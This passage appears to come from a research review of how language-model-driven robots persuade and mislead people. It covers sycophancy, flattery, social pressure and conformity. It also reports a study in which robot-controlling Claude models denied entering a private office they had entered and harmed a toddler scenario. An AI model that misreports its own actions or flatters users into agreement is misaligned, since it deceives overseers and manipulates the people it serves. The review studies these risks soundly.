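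Participants divided a fixed resource among three options, for example six hours of exercise among cardio, strength and flexibility training. Charlie then argued for whichever option had received least, and participants could change their minds. Two further tasks concerned nutrition and investment. The persuasion score was

(final amount − initial amount) ÷ (maximum amount − initial amount).

Someone who raised cardio from one hour to five would score 4 ÷ 5, or 80%.

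People moved in the direction Charlie suggested in 45.8% of the 297 conversations, but the average score was only 8.6%. For a person who started with one hour of cardio, that score means about 26 extra minutes.

| What the prompt added | Standardised total effect on persuasion | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| User: demographics, conformity, interest in the topics, earlier conversations | 0.54 | 0.022 |
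| Context: details of the training plans, menus and companies | 0.40 | 0.046 |
| Self: an extraverted, assertive, expressive personality | 0.52 | 0.099 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. By that standard, information about the user and the context increased compliance and the self-description did not. But the estimated effect of the self-description is larger than that of context, though less certain, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot's scripted personality is harmless. The context result is also fragile, because its p-value rose to 0.054 when Vonschallen and colleagues dropped the questions about Charlie's body language, a change that made the analysis fit the data slightly better. The p-value for user information was below 0.05 in both analyses.

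User information seems to have worked because Charlie used it to personalise its messages. In a sample of the conversations, Charlie personalised 48% of its messages when it had this information and 18% when it didn't. Without details of the options, it sometimes made false statements that nobody had asked for, such as recommending smoothies that weren't on the menu or quoting growth forecasts for fictional companies. Adding the details made it more accurate and probably more persuasive, so a team can't assume that a better-informed robot will have less influence.

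How much a prompt adds also depends on what the model has already learned. *Never say never* (2026) describes a related test of ChatGPT-written messages urging patients to attend physiotherapy. The messages seemed more persuasive when the prompt included the patient's age and former profession. Adding facts about the benefits of physiotherapy made no significant difference, perhaps because the model had already learned them in training.

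The theory predicts more influence from robots that see and remember their users, because these robots keep collecting knowledge about the user and the context. A care robot might notice that a resident's walking frame hasn't moved since breakfast, remember that she used to teach dancing, and suggest this afternoon's music session. If the care home wanted her to be more active, this is persuasion. But the same knowledge is still in the prompt when she asks the robot whether to sell her flat, and it may make that answer more convincing too. The test of the theory didn't cover such robots, since Charlie's knowledge of its users came from questionnaires and a few short chats.

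Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel suggest restricting an agent's access to some kinds of knowledge and telling it about its own limits. Charlie's invented smoothies show that restricting knowledge can lead an agent to make things up. It seems safer to withhold personal details that a task doesn't need than to withhold facts about the task.

### Agreement that nobody designed

Sycophancy is excessive or uncritical agreement with what a user says. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreement about facts, judgements and feelings. For example, a robot might confirm the wrong bus number, endorse a plan to stop taking a medicine, or agree that a neighbour's remark was unforgivable. A model's flattery is a by-product of its training data and of what its developers rewarded, not an attempt to get something in return, as a human's is, so its influence on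 the listener can be unintended.

Developers commonly train a language model on approval by showing people two replies to the same request and asking which is better. They use these choices to fit a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and then adjust the language model to score highly on it. Suppose that, 55% of the time, raters prefer an agreeable reply to an equally good one that disagrees. The standard formula then gives a difference in reward of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. Ideal training would multiply the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.05, the odds rise about 55-fold, and a model that used to agree half the time would agree 98% of the time. Real training has other goals and stops short of the ideal, but a slight preference among raters can still become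 a strong tendency in the model.

Researchers can measure sycophancy on questions with a right answer by counting how often a model abandons that answer under pressure. This method doesn't work for conversations about matters with no right answer, such as a quarrel between sisters. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for such conversations, developed in three studies with 877 raters. Each rater reads a conversation between a person and a chatbot and scores eight statements about the chatbot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

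| Part of the scale | What the statements cover |
|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the person's view; disagreeing with it and questioning assumptions (both scored in reverse) |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, trying to get into the person's good graces |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm about the conversation and about engaging with the person |

Chatbots prompted to flatter and agree scored higher on all three parts of the scale than chatbots prompted to challenge the user. Language models acting as raters could also tell the two apart, so a team could use these raters to screen a robot's transcripts. However, the scale measures how a chatbot comes across to an onlooker, not whether it changed the user's mind.

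Rehani and colleagues also found that the more sycophantic a chatbot seemed, the more empathetic people thought it was. The two can sound alike. If an elderly man tells his companion robot that his daughter hasn't phoned because she is selfish, a warm reply would acknowledge his disappointment, while a sycophantic one would agree that she is selfish. Both sound caring, and raters may reward both during training. A company that tries to make a model warmer can therefore unintentionally make it agree with users more. OpenAI withdrew a model update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

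Flattery may also make a model's other statements more convincing. In Jones and colleagues' transcripts, the odds that a model would persuade someone who disagreed with it were about 2.5 times as high if its first message contained flattery. In the Charlie experiment, compliments were associated with greater compliance. Neither team assigned flattery at random, so both results could have another cause. For example, the models may have complimented people more when they were already starting to agree.

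### Fewer mistakes, but more readily believed

Language models may well reduce some of these risks. Models now make fewer errors on many tasks, and GPT-5 was already more reliable than people in the comparison between them. Human advisors said something false in 35% of conversations even when their assigned answer was true, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5. Almost half of GPT-5's errors came from one question about shrinking the Earth to the size of a billiard ball, where it greatly overstated the height of Mount Everest. GPT-5 also flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, so developers can reduce flattery.

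Models can correct false beliefs as well as create them. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, participants' accuracy on factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read the AI's answers. People also resist falsehoods better when they know the subject. Pooling their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when listeners were 90% confident in the opposite answer, a model was about 17 percentage points more successful with a true answer than with a false one. When listeners were 50% confident, the advantage was about 1 point.

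The largest effects may also be unusual. Comparable studies, many of them on political and social questions, tend to find shifts of around 10 points. Jones and colleagues suggest that their figures were higher partly because reasoning puzzles suit a model's dense explanations and partly because many participants started out unsure.

A rough calculation can multiply a robot's error rate by the share of its errors that people believe. If an older robot gives 1,000 answers, of which 5% are false, and people believe 40% of the false ones, it causes 20 false beliefs. If a newer robot gives as many answers but only 1% are false, and people believe 90% of those, it causes nine, even though people are much less sceptical of it. At these error rates, the newer robot could cause more false beliefs only if people believed fewer than a fifth of the older robot's errors. The calculation leaves out how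 serious each error is, as well as sycophancy about feelings and moral leanings, which can influence people without any false statement and so won't necessarily decline as accuracy improves.

None of these experiments had a robot in the room. Participants read and typed on a screen, and Charlie appeared only in video clips. A team can estimate its own robot's error rate by checking transcripts, but to estimate how often people believe the errors, it would have to use a figure from students discussing physics puzzles with a chatbot.

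## Estimating what a physical body and the listener add to the risk

To apply the figures from students and chatbots to its own robot, a team needs to know whether people believe the same answers more readily from a machine in the room, and whether its users are easier to influence than students. In *Voice in the Machine*, Williams and colleagues expected a physical body to add a great deal to the risk. Experiments with language models haven't found that it does, although most are too small to rule it out. The listener's age and how easily she can check an answer seem to matter more.

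### The same model with and without a body

In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Lee and Mutlu, 2024), 32 people used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as a text chat, as a voice and as Pepper, the humanoid robot from the video experiment. In the voice version, the same Pepper spoke from behind a black screen. Each person did one kind of task with all three versions, either learning to make a drink, haggling over second-hand goods, packing for a trip or inventing a story.

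The versions didn't differ significantly in how humanlike, lively, likeable and intelligent people rated them. People were more satisfied with the text chat than with the voice, probably because the spoken versions misheard and interrupted them. With eight people per task and ratings that varied widely, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The interviews suggest how a body might still matter. Four of the people inventing stories were uncomfortable with the robot's presence, and one explained, "I felt like I needed to respond right away." One person learning to make a drink wanted to impress the robot because it was watching. Four of the people haggling thought the robot was the best version for building rapport. Someone who feels hurried or watched has less chance to notice that an answer is wrong, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs or decisions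 changed.

Darwesh, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs*, used a measure closer to behaviour, the number of hours participants said they would spend stuffing envelopes for a fundraiser. The fundraiser was for Katie Banks, a fictional young woman with family and money troubles. Participants read about her, then talked about her with GPT-4o through either Pepper or a voice chatbot on a laptop before giving their hours. The researchers prompted the model to sound empathetic with half the participants and neutral with the rest.

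| | Empathetic tone | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper | 3.4 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Chatbot | 4.6 hours | 3.0 hours |

Neither the body nor the tone made a significant difference. Averaged over both tones, people offered the robot 3.7 hours and the chatbot 3.8, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. But with 60 participants, the true effect of the body could plausibly be as large as half a standard deviation in either direction, or nearly an hour and a half of envelope-stuffing. The uncertainty may be even greater, because the paper reports 60 participants but the degrees of freedom in its main statistical test match a sample of 30.

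In some comparisons, the version without a body scored higher. In *Botson* (2026), people rated GPT-4o as more helpful as a voice alone (4.33) than when it spoke through a low-cost robot (2.83), but on average they trusted the two equally to give correct answers. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) reports average trust of 7.5 out of 10 for a voice agent alone and 7.05 for the same agent with an on-screen human figure, a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

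These results don't isolate the body's effect very well. Users of Botson found that the voice-only version sounded more natural and conversation with it flowed better. Darwesh's participants had to wait for a beep before speaking to Pepper, while the laptop also displayed the conversation as text. A clumsy robot's delays could have cancelled out the influence it gained from being physically present. Language models also word each reply anew, so participants in different groups didn't hear the same sentences. To isolate the body's effect, an experimenter would have to play identical recordings through a robot and a loudspeaker.

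A robot's body may help people remember what it says. In *The effect of a physical robot on vocabulary learning*, Wedenborn, Wik and colleagues (2019) taught Russian words to 15 people who knew no Russian. Each learner practised nine words with a voice, nine with an animated face on a screen and nine with a physical robot head. The learners later recalled significantly more of the words they had practised with the robot. The experiment tested only vocabulary, but if the effect also applies to statements, people might remember a robot's false claim for longer than a chatbot's.

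*Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) notes that earlier studies of robots with language models had measured acceptance and task performance, but not whether people changed their decisions to follow the robot's suggestions. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (November 2026) says researchers still need to test the effect of adding a visible body to a voice. Until they do, a team has no good basis for multiplying a chatbot's influence by some factor for the body. It can start from the chatbot figures and then measure its own robot's influence.

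### Small talk with an industrial arm

A robot without a face can still put social pressure on people. In *See You Later, Alligator*, Pineda, Brown and Huang (2025) used a Franka Emika Panda, a plain industrial arm, to help people assemble a structure from plastic pipes. Participants had to ask aloud for each yellow or green pipe, and the arm fetched it.

The researchers recruited 70 people and excluded 12, five of them because the speech recogniser worked poorly with their accents. The remaining 58 were mostly university students and staff, with an average age of 25. For 29 of them, the robot only confirmed requests, with prewritten phrases. For the other 29, it also made small talk written by GPT-4o, whose prompt included an interest the participant had named beforehand, such as music or travel. It began chatting after the third pipe request and started again after every other request.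 It also replied whenever the participant said something sociable, and always left it to the participant to end the conversation.

The table converts the paper's test statistics into effect sizes.

| Measure | Increase with small talk (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rapport with the robot | 2.5 | below 0.001 |
| Time to complete the task | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Participant's idle time | 1.0 | below 0.001 |
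| Participant's active working time | 0.0 | 0.99 |

The increase in rapport is very large, partly because a robot that only confirms pipe orders gives people little reason to feel rapport. Small talk didn't slow the work itself, but people spent more time not working. Neither boredom (p = 0.05, on the borderline) nor willingness to work with the robot again (p = 0.22) differed significantly between the groups. Software that analysed participants' faces detected more happiness and more contempt in the small-talk group.

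All 29 people in the small-talk group answered the robot, 21 of them at its first question, and together they answered 87% of its questions. Seventeen also asked it questions. Nineteen kept chatting after requesting the last pipe, when they no longer needed to talk to it, one of them for 23 turns.

Some participants would have preferred to stop. One, whose longest exchange lasted nine turns, wanted to finish the task and couldn't explain afterwards why they hadn't just told the robot to hand over the pipe. Another kept talking for ten turns after the last request and said, "I feel bad stopping it since the task was done." A third mentioned some lost holiday photos, and the robot replied that memories are what count. The participant praised its empathy and thought it "really intelligent" to have made the connection.

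Pineda and colleagues warn that a language model, especially one with a body, could create unwanted social pressure. Nobody told the arm to make people feel guilty. The pressure probably came from two ordinary design choices: the model kept asking questions, and the software never ended a conversation. A designer could reduce it by having the robot stop asking questions once it has delivered the last part, or by having it say that it is happy to work in silence.

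These accounts come from a few interviews, so they don't show how common the feeling was. The experiment also had no group that chatted with a loudspeaker, so it can't show how much the arm contributed. Novelty may explain some of the chatting, since one participant kept going because it might be the last chance to talk to a robot. A factory worker who has spent three months beside the arm might ignore it, or might feel even ruder ignoring it than the participants did.

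### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Rapport can also make a robot's mistakes more damaging. *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2026) reports an experiment on this with Pepper. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 healthy men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met an expressive Pepper that made eye contact, gestured and nodded, and the others met a motionless Pepper that said the same things. A hidden human operator controlled both versions from a script, so the study tested the effects of a robot's behavior, not a language model's.

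Each man had three sessions with the robot, all with the same structure:

1. They chatted for four minutes about a subject such as travel or food.
2. The man imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items. The robot argued for one he hadn't chosen.
3. He ranked five paintings, heard the robot's criticism and could change his ranking.

In the first two sessions, the robot made sense. In the third, it interrupted the man, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself, and defended its choices illogically. The researchers recorded how often he changed a decision to match the robot's advice, asked him about trust, and measured activity at the front of his brain with a wearable light sensor. They also tested his saliva for oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding.

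Once the robot began making mistakes, its influence on decisions fell by more than half, trust in it fell sharply, and participants' oxytocin rose. Men with more oxytocin during the errors trusted the expressive robot less and followed its advice less often. Topoglu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of vigilance towards a partner who is breaking the rules.

The published accounts differ over how much worse the expressive robot did. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and further. Drexel reports that trust fell sharply for both versions. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, who ran the study, write in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026) that errors reduced trust and influence with either version, and that expressiveness changed how the men's brains handled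 the errors. The evidence that errors reduce trust and influence is therefore stronger than the evidence that expressiveness makes the loss worse. The proposed chain from brain activity through oxytocin and trust to behaviour comes from exploratory analyses, with only about 25 men in each group.

The errors also came in the last session, when the men may have been tired of the robot anyway. Topoglu and colleagues checked this with analyses that varied the order and found small but consistent support for their explanation.

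Nods and eye contact normally show that someone is following a conversation. A robot that nods is therefore easier to engage with, but people also come to expect it to understand them. If it then interrupts with nonsense, it seems to have only pretended to listen, and people react as they might to a rude colleague. A motionless robot doesn't create that expectation, so the same interruption looks like a malfunction. Good speech can also raise expectations. One of Kim's participants found Pepper's random movements "kind of creepy" because it talked so well.

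This wariness protects people only from mistakes they can recognise. Anybody can tell when a robot interrupts or talks nonsense, but without feedback, people in Jones and colleagues' experiments didn't learn to discount a chatbot's fluent false answers. An expressive robot with a good language model could therefore keep people engaged through its gestures and rarely make them wary, because they wouldn't notice its errors. No experiment has yet tested this combination. Conversely, a patient who has stopped listening to a robot because it interrupts her may ignore its correct warning about a wet floor.

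### Why children give in where adults resist

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people will deny what they can plainly see to agree with a group. He asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all named the same wrong line. Participants agreed with the actors on 32% of these trials.

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with three Naos, humanoid robots 58 cm tall, in place of the actors. Each participant judged 18 sets of lines, and on 12 of them the robots all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. Other participants did the test alone, and some adults did it with three human actors.

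| Participants | Company | Number | Accuracy when the company was wrong, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 69 | Three humans | 20 | Lower (p < 0.00001) |
| Adults aged 18 to 69 | Three robots | 20 | No significant difference (p = 0.48) |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | Three robots | 22 | Lower (p = 0.002) |

When the children with robots made a mistake on these trials, they chose the same line as the robots 74% of the time. Each trial had two wrong lines, so random mistakes would have matched the robots' answer about half the time. The children's accuracy didn't fall on the six trials where the robots were right, so the robots hadn't simply distracted them.

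Vollmer and colleagues mention that the children may have been deferring to the adult experimenter who brought the robots. This makes little practical difference for a school, because an adult will have brought the robot there too. The study didn't test children with human actors, so it can't show whether robots influence children more or less than classmates do. The adult groups were also so small that the study could have missed a modest effect.

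Children's accounts of their own behavior may be unreliable. In *Who will you imitate?*, school groups played an imitation game with a Nao robot, and the children said they had copied its odd movements more than the videos showed. The researchers suspect that the children gave the answer they thought was right. Somebody testing a talking toy would do better to watch children than to ask them.

Adults don't always resist robots' influence. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 students and researchers chose which of two words better described a set of pictures. They then heard the opinions of two Furhats, robot heads with projected faces, and could change their answers. Participants changed about one answer in four when both robots disagreed with them. One robot talked about the human experiences in the pictures and the other about features like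 colour, but participants showed no clear preference for following either.

The researchers had chosen pictures that fitted both words, so participants lost nothing by changing an answer, and doing so might even have been sensible. The line test gave participants no such reason to change their answers. Psychologists distinguish normative influence, going along with others to be accepted, from informational influence, treating their answers as evidence. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) cites earlier research in which people were more subject to normative influence from humans than from machines, while informational influence was similar for humans, robots and computers. This could also explain why a body adds so little in the comparisons with chatbots. If adults mainly treat a robot as a source of information, they have little reason to believe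 it more because it has a body.

González-Oliveras and colleagues also tested how secondary school students respond when a robot is confidently wrong about something they have studied. Twenty-two students worked through a three-part geometry problem with a Furhat. In the last part, every student produced evidence for the correct solution, and the robot then argued for an incorrect one. Three accepted its solution immediately, 11 accepted it after a debate and eight never accepted it. In total, 64% accepted the incorrect solution (95% confidence interval roughly 43% to 80%).

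The researchers had the robot follow a preset incorrect solution to imitate the errors a language model might make. No group debated with a person or a screen, so the result doesn't show that the robot's body mattered. The researchers hypothesize, for later studies to test, that students resist less if they use chatbots often, and that a neutral tone without signs of doubt makes a wrong argument more credible. The second hypothesis fits Wu and colleagues' finding that neutral answers persuaded people more than hedged ones. Half of the students accepted the robot's answer only after the debate, so a tutor robot that stated its answer once and then sent the student back to the textbook would probably mislead fewer of them.

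Having several robots in a room may add to their influence. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which watching a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed people's liking for a topic more than direct persuasion did. A robot can therefore influence people it isn't talking to, as with bystanders who hear its clarifying question.

### Older people, patients and staff

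Designers who worry about influence often have older people living alone, patients and junior staff in mind, but there is much less evidence about these groups. Vollmer and colleagues tested adults who averaged 31 years old, and they call for studies with older participants. Participants in the experiments with language models have mostly been students.

The case for extra caution with ill or older people rests on what makes other people easier to influence. Jones and colleagues found that people accept false answers more readily when they are unsure and get no feedback. A patient who asks a ward robot about a new drug is likely to be in that position. An older man who lives alone may also have nobody nearby to ask for a second opinion, and if the robot provides most of his company, he may find it harder than Pineda's participants did to end a conversation early. Age and illness don't themselves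 make someone credulous, though, and a retired pharmacist may be much harder to mislead about tablets than a healthy student.

Authority could matter for both patients and staff. Vollmer and colleagues point out that a robot usually belongs to a person or an organisation and may carry some of its owner's social pressure. A nurse might follow a robot's suggestion because the hospital installed it, even if she doesn't think much of the robot. However, Pusceddu and colleagues cite research in which people didn't see robots as leaders even when experimenters introduced them as leaders, and other research in which team members preferred to follow human colleagues. Those results concern a robot's own authority, so they may not apply to a robot that seems to speak for management.

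### Taking over a robot's words

People who talk together tend to settle on the same words for things, which linguists call lexical entrainment. If one person keeps saying "couch", the other may stop saying "sofa". *Persistent Lexical Entrainment in HRI* describes an experiment in which people adopted words from a robot and kept using them after the interaction ended.

A larger experiment found the same with a chatbot. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), people played a picture-selection game with an AI partner that consistently used particular words. They used those words well above chance in their spoken descriptions. After a three-minute distraction, they described nine new pictures for an imaginary human partner and still favoured the chatbot's words. Only 15 of the 496 participants noticed the pattern in its word choice, so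 a survey asking users whether a robot had changed how they talk would probably miss the effect.

Robots don't influence every part of language equally. In *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots*, Beckner, Racz and colleagues (2016) found that people forming English past tenses in a group conformed to humans but not to robots. One possible reason robots influence some parts of language more than others is that sharing a word for an object helps two partners understand each other, whereas sharing a past-tense form rarely does.

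Most borrowed words are harmless, and a shared vocabulary makes conversation easier, but words that carry a judgement are a risk. If a care robot's reports keep describing residents who turn down lunch as "non-compliant", staff may start using the word too, and may then treat a choice about food as misbehaviour. The experiments tested names for pictures, so they support the idea that staff may adopt the word, but not that it may change how they see residents' choices. They also measured persistence over minutes, while a care assistant might hear the word every day for a year. A team can search the robot's transcripts for such labels and replace them with better ones before staff start using them.

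### Features that change the risk

| Feature of the body, setting or listener | Likely effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A physical body instead of a voice or screen | No clear change in adults' trust or willingness to help | Weak: small studies, mostly null results |
| A robot that watches and waits for an answer | People feel hurried or observed | Weak: interviews |
| Frequent small talk | Much more rapport; some people feel obliged to continue | Moderate for rapport, weak for obligation |
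| Mistakes that listeners notice | Less trust and less influence | Moderate: one controlled study, men only |
| Expressive gestures | More engagement, perhaps a greater loss of trust after mistakes | Weak to moderate: accounts differ on the loss |
| Listeners aged 7 to 9 | More conformity to a group of robots | Moderate: one controlled experiment |
| Adults who can see the right answer | Little conformity to robots | Moderate: several null results, some exceptions |
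| Questions whose answers are hard to check | More acceptance of false answers | Moderate for chatbots, weak for robots |
| Older, ill or subordinate listeners | Possibly more influence | Very weak: mainly inference from other groups |
| Repeated use of particular words | Listeners adopt them without noticing | Moderate over minutes, unknown over months |

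## Choosing which parts of the robot the language model controls

A team can rarely choose who will listen to its robot, but it can choose how much of the robot's speech and movement a language model controls. Hunt and colleagues sort robots by where language enters the system: from people to the robot, from the robot to people, between robots, or inside the robot's own planning. A designer can use a language model at any of these points and ordinary software at the others. Four arrangements cover most of the choices that matter for influence:

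- translation only, where the model turns speech into a formal command and other software does the rest, including the talking
- wording only, where other software settles what to say and the model phrases it
- free conversation, where the model talks with people while other software acts
- full control, where one general model both talks and acts.

### One order, four robots

Suppose a grandson tells a robot, "Bring grandmother her pills." The kitchen has two bottles, one of her blood pressure tablets and one of her sleeping pills, and the robot's log shows that she took a blood pressure tablet at eight this morning.

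When the language model is used only for translation, it produces a command such as bring(pills(grandmother), grandmother). Other software then looks for the pills, runs its checks and picks a template for the robot to say. Nobody hears the model's own output, and a simple program can reject any command that isn't on an approved list. But a valid command can still be wrong. If the grandson says "Don't bring her pills until she's eaten" and the model drops the condition, the command passes and the robot announces that it is bringing the pills. Hunt and colleagues describe one remedy, a system that first generates a picture of its intended result, giving the user time to step in. A talking robot could read the command back instead, although asking "You want me to bring her pills now?" also implies that it is willing to bring them.

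If the model controls only the wording, the other software might send it a record that means "tablet taken, 8:00". The model turns this into "You had your tablet at eight, so you're all set for today." If she is due another tablet this evening, the second half is false, and the model added it. A program or a person can catch the addition by comparing the sentence with the record, but the comparison won't catch a problem in the record itself. For example, if the software requests a "which one?" question, the model will phrase it politely, and the grandson may still conclude that either bottle is safe for her to take now.

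A robot that converses freely might say "Of course, I'll get them right away!" while the software that controls its movement, having read the log, keeps it still. The pipe-fetching arm in Pineda and colleagues' experiment was a milder case because the language model wrote only its small talk. Grandmother could also ask whether to take two tablets to make up for yesterday, and the model would answer without input from any other component.

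A language model with full control of the robot examines the camera image, chooses a bottle, hands it over and says "Here are your blood pressure tablets." If it has mistaken sleeping pills for the blood pressure tablets, the action and the sentence contain the same mistake and seem to confirm each other. However, the model also receives the results of its actions, so it is less likely to promise a delivery that the robot doesn't make.

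| Arrangement | Routes of influence the model opens | What the designer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | False statements and implied willingness, through mistranslated orders | Every formal command, before the robot acts on it |
| Wording only | Invented details, pressure through tone, identity suggested by choice of words | Every sentence, against the content it should express |
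| Free conversation | All five, including weak replies to offensive remarks | Commands to the motors in advance, speech mostly in transcripts |
| Full control | All five, plus whatever people infer from the robot's actions | Calls to named skills if the robot has them, otherwise movements and transcripts |

A robot's templates, synthetic voice and body can influence people under any of these arrangements, so a team that uses the language model only for translation still has to check them.

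### The Scarecrow argument

*Scarecrows in Oz* (Williams, Matuszek and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers can use language models as replaceable parts inside a robot's software, but that putting ChatGPT directly on a robot to talk with people may be "a recipe for disaster".

Williams and colleagues mainly object that language models generate fluent text without regard to whether it is true or morally acceptable. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without caring about the truth. They think it is more dangerous in robots than in chatbots because experiments have found robots persuasive. They also cite Ehud Reiter, a pioneer of text generation, who concluded from 30 years of research that readers prefer accurate but badly written text to fluent text with errors.

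A second objection concerns the robot's identity. Williams and colleagues expect language models to give robots "the white male default voice of the internet" because the models learn from internet text. Designers who accept that voice also give up a decision that many roboticists now make with the community that will use the robot. The last objection is that researchers can't establish why a robot said what it did, because a model's output can change between runs and between versions, and companies keep its workings private.

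These risks depend on which part of the robot's software the model controls. Williams and colleagues distinguish four tasks a model might perform: parsing speech, managing the dialogue, responding to norm violations, and wording sentences. At the extremes, they contrast a model that writes free-text replies to users, which could well produce hate speech, with one that translates tasks into Linear Temporal Logic, which is very unlikely to. In this notation for the order and timing of events, F(delivered) means that the pills arrive at some point, and G(¬holding_sleeping_pills) means that the robot never holds the sleeping pills. If the designer allows only symbols like these, the model cannot express an insult or a compliment.

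They don't rank the places in between, but their reasoning suggests an order. A wording model can add a stereotype or an invented detail, but software can look for these because it has the sentence's intended meaning to check against. A dialogue manager chooses the kind of reply, so it can make the robot ask a question when it should refuse. Responses to norm violations seem the riskiest, because no sensor reading can show whether the robot answered a sexist joke appropriately. A team should therefore hand these responses to a model last.

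Roboticists use a "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person does the job of an unfinished component, as the operator behind Pepper did in Topoglu and colleagues' experiment. A "Scarecrow" is a language model in the same role, named after the character without a brain in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. For example, a student who wants to study emotion with the DIARC architecture would normally have to learn a difficult grammar formalism just to turn text into logic, but could prompt a model to do it instead.

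Williams and colleagues consider this acceptable when the component isn't what the researchers are studying, when they lack the resources to build a proper one, and when they report what they did. They describe hidden operators and crude placeholders as indefensible in a deployed product, so working in such an experiment doesn't make a robot ready for a care home. But they say that if a language model were the best parser available and met every need, it would be a sound permanent component and not a Scarecrow. Their position is more permissive than that of *Voice in the Machine*, which advised researchers to avoid large language models for robot speech altogether.

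### Do the objections hold for models of 2026?

Developers now train language models towards a chosen character after the models have learned to predict text, so the claim that nobody designs them for accuracy or morality is out of date. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training but concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

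*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether good behaviour in text carries over to robots. Five Claude models faced six everyday situations, both in written hypotheticals and while controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the hypotheticals, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

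The researchers designed these situations to bring out failures, so the figures aren't an estimate of how often a household robot would do the same. But they do show that a team can't judge a robot's honesty by testing its model in a chat window.

Frankfurt's term "bullshit" fits some of these failures badly. He distinguishes the bullshitter, who ignores the truth, from the liar, who keeps track of it in order to hide it. A robot that denies an entry it knows about is closer to lying, and one that has misread the room is mistaken. Better perception would help with the misread room, while the denial calls for a log that the model can't edit. The 2023 diagnosis therefore fits less well now, but its practical advice, not to trust a robot's account of what it has done, still looks right for the models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested.

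Similarly, a model with a deliberately trained character no longer simply speaks in the internet's default voice. But Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because it was trained on human text, and a written character doesn't prove that a model treats every accent or dialect equally. The complaint about designers giving up a decision also still applies, because a care home that installs such a model gets the same character as every other customer, written by a company for general use.

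### Robots run by general models

Giving a language model full control of a robot was barely possible when the Scarecrow paper came out. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Google's 2022 SayCan system used a language model to break a task into steps, but other software had to carry out each step. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a language model with vision that it had trained to output robot actions directly. Developers call this kind of system a vision-language-action model. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares RT-2 to GPT-3 in its importance for robotics. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released its latest vision-language-action model, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

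In 2026, general models not built specifically for robots began to do the same job. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and people soon found that it could specify exact positions for a robot's gripper. It briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models. But it pauses for seconds before a movement and is too large to run on a robot. The researchers Kai Williams interviewed disagree about whether such models will replace specialised ones.

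*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) used Astra to run a Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. Robots of this kind commonly have three layers: a general model that reasons, a vision-language-action model that turns its decisions into commands, and a controller that moves the joints. *HomeBody* removed the middle layer. Astra calls a skill from a library, receives the result and then chooses the next.

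One of their demonstrations is much like the pills example. A person says, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" and also asks the robot to throw out a carton that has gone bad. The medicine is out of sight, so the system finds the right drawer in images it saved while exploring. The robot opens the drawer, hands over the medicine and then throws out the carton.

The project's page demonstrates five skills: picking, placing, opening a drawer, picking from a drawer and navigating. A designer could read which skill Astra called and on which object, which is more than a stream of gripper positions would show. But all five skills are movements, and the demonstrations don't document what such a robot would tell the person if, for instance, the drawer held two bottles or it had brought the wrong one.

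Other projects connect the conversation to the action more directly. humanoid.guide's *OpenClaw Connects AI Agents to Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot* describes software that lets people command the same humanoid and get feedback from it through messaging apps, with Claude, GPT or DeepSeek models in between. Chain of Thought's *Can a language model actually control a robot?* (2026) describes a 3D-printable robot dog that hobbyists can build and that takes spoken instructions through Google's Gemini models. Few people live with such machines yet. Companies are only starting to test humanoids for home use, and experts told CBS News, in *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, that wider adoption will take years.

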